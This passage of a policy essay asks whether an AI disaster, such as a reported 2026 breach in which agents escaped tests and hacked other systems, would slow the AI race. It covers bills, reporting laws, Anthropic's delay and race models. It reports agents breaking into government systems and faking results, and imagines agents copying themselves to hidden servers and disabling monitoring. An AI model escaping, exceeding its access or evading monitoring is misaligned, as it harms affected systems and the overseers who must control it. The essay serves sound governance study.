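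In mid-September, Republican senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by "unanimous consent", which lets a bill pass without a vote unless a senator objects. The press called it a "kill switch" bill. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, as Bolt (2026) reports approvingly in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

Mark Warner, a Democrat, wanted a law requiring safety tests before companies release new models. On 29 September, the day of the accord, he asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

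These two defeats show that the bills' supporters hadn't secured an ordinary vote, but not that most senators opposed the bills, because one objection was enough each time and no other senator had to take a position. Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut". Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections.

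Lack of public support is an unlikely explanation. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, more than a year before the breach, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Such polls don't show how much people care about AI rules compared with issues like prices, or whether the rules would change their vote. But a disaster that mainly made the public favour regulation would add to support that already existed.

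The White House also preferred to cooperate with the industry. The vice president praised that approach over regulation on the day of the accord, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In Kingdon's terms, officials had recognised a problem and specialists had written proposals, but the politics stream wasn't ready.

### Powers that governments already had

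The European Union could respond under an existing law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed the European Commission to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

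These would be the closest thing to a binding response so far. But governments had agreed the Act two years before the breach, and the start date for these powers was already set. The breach gave the Commission a reason to use them. The Commission may not succeed, because the Act exempts research, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the European rules apply to the products a company sells but not to the testing during which the agents escaped.

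The US government had also shown that it could stop a release. In June, before the breach, it forced Anthropic to take its best models off the market for about 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, Parekh notes. It used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The episode suggests that governments can act firmly before a disaster, but companies learn little about what they must do to be safe when a government uses such a power case by case.

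Cooperation with China has been more limited. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Governments settled for a similar reporting arrangement after Chernobyl.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

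On 30 November, Amodei announced a more concrete step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security weren't yet good enough for its next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

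The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is small mainly because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the other developers haven't stopped anything.

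Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of both, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
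|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. The two sets aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland stresses that the figures are the middle of a wide range, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Waiting periods delay progress by more than their own length because they apply to one model after another. The extra delay is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

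These delays are all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks even that would be too short. The AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because China isn't that many years behind, the group wants the United States to pause now and negotiate. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

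The estimates leave out any benefit from work done during the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft or to find a fault in its training, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as early. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post points out that it is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Moving researchers may matter more than the delay, because it increases how much safety work the company does every week.

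### Did the industry slow down?

There is little sign of restraint in what the companies released. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant, Basu reports. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, and beat the earlier trend. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. Much of the work on these models probably began before September, so models released in 2027 will be a better test of whether the calls for restraint had any effect.

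Investors were deterred only briefly. In a leaked draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. On 19 November it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The price fell below the offer price of $83 within a week. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that it then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on news of Amodei's second essay.

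One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. That fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that postponing a training run by six weeks slows progress by only a few days. If that estimate is right, Anthropic has given up little of its lead, even if the delay reduces its sales.

### How much of this did the breach cause?

The breach is one of several possible causes, and they are hard to separate. Martin attributes the change in public opinion to the breach, growing evidence of misuse, and the accumulated effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience of AI. As an example of misuse, he cites Anthropic's report that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help them make biological weapons. Amodei names faster progress before he names the breach. The argument in the employees' July statement is based on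 the automation of AI research.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, but the chief executives didn't call for restraint until 53 days later, within about a week of Coxon's warning. In the meantime, other companies disclosed their incidents and the outside researchers published their findings. So the breach may have persuaded Amodei, as he says, while the resignations and his essay did more to attract attention from Congress and the press.

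The breach most clearly influenced the accord's first layer, a request that companies ensure their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The request is too specific to have come from a general fear of fast progress.

The breach is less clearly the cause of the November delay. Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He presumably meant incidents at Anthropic, and because he thinks every developer should act as if the breach had happened to it, he could well have had the breach in mind when raising the company's standards. But by his account, Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with the model it was about to train. If that is true, a developer can take precautions without a new accident to prompt it.

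It is also too early for a final count. The American nuclear operators took nine months to set up their inspection body, and Congress took eight months after the elixir deaths to pass the drug law. By early December, less than five months had passed since the breach.

### Are the calls for restraint self-interested?

Some critics think AI companies talk about danger because it is good for business. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would suit it and burden its competitors. A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people were using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence.

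A slowdown could help the leading companies keep their lead, since a rival that is behind has to move faster than they do to catch up. Large companies can also afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. And, as Heidy Khlaaf argued about the breach, frightening stories make a company's products sound powerful.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The company had also supported California's SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That support is evidence against the claim that Anthropic is trying to crush start-ups. In the November essay, he describes how he thinks a careful company influences others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do this, he says, those companies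 become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the race.

His account is plausible, but he is judging his own company. The employees and former employees could also be wrong about the danger, but they are somewhat better witnesses because Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, and staff who own shares stand to lose money if growth slows.

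Other critics accept the danger and complain that the companies are doing far too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says he should have written 85. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude remain once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Waiting 14 days after each would create a total delay of 84 days, or less if research continues during the wait.

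Anthropic's motives may matter less than the dispute over them suggests. In the formal models, even a selfish developer can want a common rule while doing very little alone. Anthropic chose a 14-day waiting period for itself but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, which is roughly what those models predict for a selfish developer and for a sincere one that fears being overtaken. Anthropic would give better evidence of sincerity by supporting a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, such as a longer waiting period for whichever company has the most capable model.

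## Whether a larger AI disaster would slow the race

The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and so far it has led mainly to disclosures, a voluntary accord and bills that haven't passed. Many people expect a worse accident to achieve more. For that to happen, it would have to come before an unsurvivable one, and somebody would have to detect the failure and trace it to AI. The people with the power to act would then have to care, and they would need a remedy that works, covers every serious competitor and lasts.

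### Do leaders need a disaster?

Some politicians want to see harm before they regulate. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits of AI companies and a way to shut their models down. They called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it. When Mission Local contacted the eight members after the Hugging Face breach, two said they didn't regret opposing the bill, and most of the others declined to comment or didn't reply. Waiting has an advantage, because a law written before anyone has seen a failure may regulate the wrong thing. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, argues against waiting, saying that in national security "you don't wait for an attack".

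Campaigners for a pause in AI development object that a disaster would help only if people already knew what kind of event would show that AI is dangerous, recognised it quickly, and knew what to do next. The essay against counting on disasters to help imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. Each hospital reports only its own deaths, and one blames a power cut while another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, campaigners have to explain the danger now, whether or not a disaster is coming.

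Some readers of that essay replied that sudden events still matter, because they briefly make politicians willing to listen. They suggested keeping proposals ready for such a moment and not wasting credibility before it. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a proposal is easier to pass if people already understand the problem.

An essay from August 2026 argues that leaders may act without any disaster, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. There is some evidence that a warning can prompt action without deaths. According to LaCasse (2026), people close to talks on a bipartisan Senate bill told Semafor that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for the bill, though the talks stalled. But leaders who fear a technology may want to have it first. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, and although governments grasped the danger of those weapons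 early, the United States and the Soviet Union then built tens of thousands of warheads.

### Detecting a failure and tracing it to AI

Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that the public knew about the AI hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible.

Later disclosures were slower. An OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems in June 2026, including a portal for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found out in August and told the government in mid-September by emailing a public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) use both cases to argue that the law leaves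 too much to the companies.

Several laws do require developers to report incidents:

| Law | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury after a theft of weights or a loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer outside a test |
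| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| The EU's AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure |

Fischer and Presta write that no escape so far has clearly met the American definition. A California official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may not see the report, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law, as Sidley notes.

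The European definition is broader but vague. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and the office judged the information insufficient. Fischer and Presta say the Act arguably didn't require a report. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI has also filed a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki without doing any damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. So a company may report more than the law clearly requires, particularly when journalists already know about the incident.

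A disaster with hundreds of deaths would meet every reporting threshold, but a developer can report its model's part in a disaster only if it knows about it. If agents broke into a power company from hijacked computers, the company would see an intruder, but the developer might see nothing unusual. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source, and rules on what data developers must keep. It also recommends that developers report near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use, with some legal protection for those that report early.

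Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body to investigate AI incidents, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand documents and testimony after a plane crash. They note that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face breach did so with OpenAI's consent, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. METR's proposal relies more on the companies, which would track incidents and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and the training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, The Decoder reports.

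In November members of both parties proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). From 2022 the United States had a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks but couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. An executive order had created it, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of American telephone companies. A board created by an act of Congress would be harder to abolish.

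### Moving the people who decide

The number of deaths in a disaster is a poor guide to how governments respond. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two wars. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and researchers still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory accident. That possibility alone might have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but *If Anyone Builds It* points out that such research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

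The same online supplement cites the invasion of Iraq as an example of how a government can also overreact. Iraq had little to do with the 2001 attacks, but some American officials already wanted to topple its government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Similarly, politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a minor accident to do it. This supports the campaigners' argument that preparation matters more than the size of the shock, though it also shows that a prepared group can use a shock badly.

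Australia's response is the best evidence that a small failure can be enough to prompt regulation. Its prime minister called the health portal breach "minor" for people's privacy, but his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a quick review and announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The regulator and the bill are still plans, and one of the recommendations asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting. Australia also has less to lose from regulation than the United States, because no frontier developer is based in Australia.

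People might also draw too narrow a lesson from a disaster. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes, so any survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system and might seem to prove nothing about a stronger one. Voters may well see it that way. But the Hugging Face agents were weak by this standard, and Amodei still concluded from them that stronger agents could be far more dangerous. Experts can draw the same kind of conclusion from a disaster, and politicians might accept it if the experts mostly agreed.

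### What governments could do the next day

After a disaster, politicians mostly choose from proposals that already exist, and Congress has several.

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow down, suspend or shut down dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). Companies would have to keep records for investigators, including the model's weights.
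- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe. An order would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and renewing it would take a new finding. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if it did no harm.
- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it faces long odds.

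The first two bills deal with stopping a dangerous model, which is easier than making the next one safe. After the steamboat explosions of 1852, Congress could require a pressure test because engineers knew why boilers burst. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model will behave well when it isn't being monitored. If investigators couldn't find the cause within 90 days, the government would have to either keep the model switched off without knowing what to fix or let the company restart it. A temporary stop would still prevent further harm and give investigators time.

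A shutdown can also cause harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. A good emergency plan would specify who can give the order, how essential services would manage without the model, and how officials would check that every copy had stopped. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for the government to promote including responses to AI incidents in existing emergency procedures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. That is sensible, but it only asks for plans to be made. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify how the Commerce Department would work with the FBI and the agencies that defend computer networks.

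The EU is further ahead because it already has the power to restrict a model. But Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that its AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". These may work well for a dispute over paperwork, but they would be too slow if agents were spreading within hours.

The law also doesn't fully cover responsibility for what AI agents do. The main American law against hacking applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so it is hard to apply when an agent does this on its own. Australia's review suggests a possible remedy, which is to make it an offence not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to face criminal charges because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

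### China and open-weight models

A law that covers only American companies would leave the United States worried about losing its lead. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes this worry as one of the main obstacles to a slowdown. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argues on interest.co.nz that racing won't keep the United States ahead either if China can eventually copy or steal each breakthrough. He thinks lasting safety will need some international cooperation, as nuclear arms control did.

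China could build on its existing rules for reporting AI incidents. By July 2025, only China and the EU had made such reports mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). An AI accident could also threaten the Chinese government's control as much as any other government's. But reporting an accident to one's own government is much easier than letting a rival government check that a data centre isn't training a stronger model. A disaster could make rival governments want an agreement without giving them a way to verify it, so researchers would have to develop verification methods beforehand.

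Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A government can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies from thousands of private computers. If an open-weight model caused the disaster, the remedy might come too late to stop people from using that model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, says "the genie is out of the bottle", because countless open-weight models are already available and many come from abroad.

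A common rule could still slow the race without recalling models that people have already downloaded. It would have to limit the training of new frontier models by all developers, including those that release open weights. Such training takes large data centres, which governments can find more easily than downloaded files. China is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than open weights to slowing the frontier, though open weights are probably the bigger obstacle to cleaning up after a failure.

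### How long a rule would have to last

Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in July that they had paused development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. After a disaster, a government might similarly impose a strict rule and lift it once companies had fixed the particular fault. The longer the rule lasted, the more it would cost companies and the less voters would remember the accident.

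However, a temporary rule could do some lasting good. In Gan's model, a rule that can delay AI by at most a year still reduces risk about two fifths as much as the best common rule, because after the rule ends, developers keep what they learned from safety research. If they spent the year building up computing power and secretly preparing their next models, the benefit would be much smaller.

### Three imagined failures

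Suppose a company sends its self-driving cars a faulty update and they kill 40 people in an afternoon. In a second case, AI agents cause a week-long power failure in several European countries that kills hundreds. In a third, agents inside a frontier developer copy themselves to hidden servers and start disabling the company's monitoring, but staff stop them before anyone outside is affected.

| | Faulty car update | Week-long power failure | Takeover stopped in a laboratory |
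|---|---|---|---|
| Traced to AI? | Within days | Perhaps after months | Quickly, by the company |
| Moves those who decide? | Road safety officials | Many governments | Experts, if they hear of it |
| Remedy ready? | Recalls and gradual updates | Better isolation and backup systems | Only a partial one |
| Covers every competitor? | Those selling cars in that country | Perhaps in Europe | Only with international agreement |
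| Would it last? | Probably | Partly | Doubtful |

The car accident would pass most of the steps but have little effect on the race. Officials would write rules about cars, as they did after the Uber and Cruise accidents, and frontier developers would carry on as before. The rules would improve road safety, but the second claim would be true only in a narrow sense, because the rules wouldn't apply to the companies whose models could do the most harm.

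Difficulty tracing the power failure to AI would probably keep it from producing new rules. Grid operators would suspect equipment faults, the weather and foreign hackers before they suspected a misaligned agent. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear from early accounts whether AI had played a part. By the time investigators blamed AI for a power failure, governments might already have bought backup generators and blamed a hostile country. People could also argue over whether the European reporting duty applied, since a power failure that ends after a week isn't obviously "irreversible", although the deaths would count. If investigators could show quickly that the same model had caused the failures in every country, this would be the most likely of the three disasters to produce an international rule. It would then meet most of the conditions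 that helped after Chernobyl.

The attempted takeover would provide the best evidence about the greater danger but create the least public pressure. Under SB 53, the company would probably have to report it, because the agents had deceived their developer outside a test. But the report would go to a state office with no duty to publish it, and there would be no victims or pictures. The company could say its safeguards had worked, which would reassure many people. The episode would most likely never reach politicians. It could still change the industry if the company told its rivals and let outsiders study the agents, because the people running the rival companies would understand what had nearly happened.

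These cases suggest that people may learn little about the largest danger from ordinary deaths, even though those deaths attract attention. A failure that does reveal this danger may kill nobody and stay secret.

### How a disaster could speed up the race

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans worried that the same rockets could carry nuclear weapons, and they built more rockets of their own. An AI accident that showed how powerful the technology was could likewise lead countries to build more of it. A general who learned that escaped agents had taken over a country's networks in a day might want such agents under military command.

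AI companies could also present faster progress as the remedy. If Anyone Builds It imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, after which the companies ask for permission to "rush ahead" with an AI that can defend against pandemics. They could make this argument honestly, since AI does help defenders find security flaws and design vaccines, and a country under attack needs those abilities soon. But rushing ahead would mean building the next model before anyone understood the last one.

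The effect would also depend on who caused the disaster. If a Chinese model killed people in Taiwan, many American politicians would take it as a reason to build faster, and China might draw the same conclusion if an American model did the damage. Either government might then put its developers under military control. That could help, because a government doesn't need to please investors and can order several companies to stop competing. But it would hide the work from outside researchers, and the two governments would still be racing each other.

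A disaster might also ruin one company while its rivals continue the race. Whether this makes the race safer depends on which company is ruined. Suppose three developers in the model by Armstrong and colleagues have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.65, everyone knows this, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so it can maintain 30% safety, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If an accident removes the leader, the next developer is ahead by only 0.05 and can maintain only 5% safety, so the chance of disaster rises to 95%. If the accident removes the second developer instead, the leader is ahead by 0.35 and can maintain 35% safety, so the chance falls to 65%.

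Gan's model gives a more optimistic result, because in it two evenly matched rivals race less dangerously than three. In practice, though, a ruined company's researchers and paying customers would move to its competitors, so the survivors might speed up even though there were fewer of them.

### Why more fear doesn't remove the prize

Some AI leaders don't seem to need a disaster to convince them of the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

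In Gan's model, a developer convinced that the danger is greater may still not slow down alone. Suppose another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 1%. That is enough to justify the delay under a rule that binds all three developers, but far below the roughly 8.3% that one of them would require before slowing down by itself. If a disaster makes everyone think the hazard is three times as high, the estimated reduction rises to 3%, and the lone developer still refuses. Its estimate of the hazard would have to rise more than eightfold to change its decision, because most of the 8.3% comes from competition for the prize, which an accident elsewhere doesn't change.

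The strongest reply comes from Fudenberg and Koh's first model, where fear can change firms' behaviour without a law. In the earlier numerical example, the firms can't sustain restraint if both put the hazard at 0.3, but restraint becomes possible, though not certain, if a disaster raises their estimate to 0.7. A public disaster could help in a way that private warnings can't, because each firm would know that the other had seen it and might expect the other to slow down. But each would still need to see soon enough whether the other had slowed down.

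A disaster is therefore more likely to slow the race if it changes what companies gain by winning or what they can find out about one another. Liability and shared profits could change what they gain, and inspections could change what they can find out. Governments could introduce any of these measures without waiting for a disaster, though a disaster might make governments more willing to act.

### Is it wrong to hope for a disaster?

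Some people who worry about AI have openly hoped for a warning shot. The obvious objection is that the victims would not have agreed to die for better AI policy. The August essay adds that it is insulting to assume the public can't understand a danger until it kills somebody.

Someone could defend such a disaster by arguing that if it killed 1,000 people but lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average. But this assumes that the disaster would lower the chance at all. It might instead be blamed on something other than AI, lead only to rules about cars, or start a military programme. The deaths are the only certain part of the calculation, because the disaster could also raise the chance of extinction.

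Hoping for a disaster could also corrupt people's judgment. A researcher who thought an accident would be useful might be slower to report a fault or exaggerate a minor one. If the public learned of either, it would have good reason to distrust safety researchers. One reader of the cavalry essay suggests hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when politicians are paying attention for any reason. A resignation or a near miss can create one.

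It is acceptable to prepare for an AI disaster, as hospitals prepare for earthquakes, while also trying to prevent one. Most of the preparation would be useful even if no disaster came. An investigator with legal powers could study near misses, and better ways of tracing AI agents would help against criminals as well as accidents.
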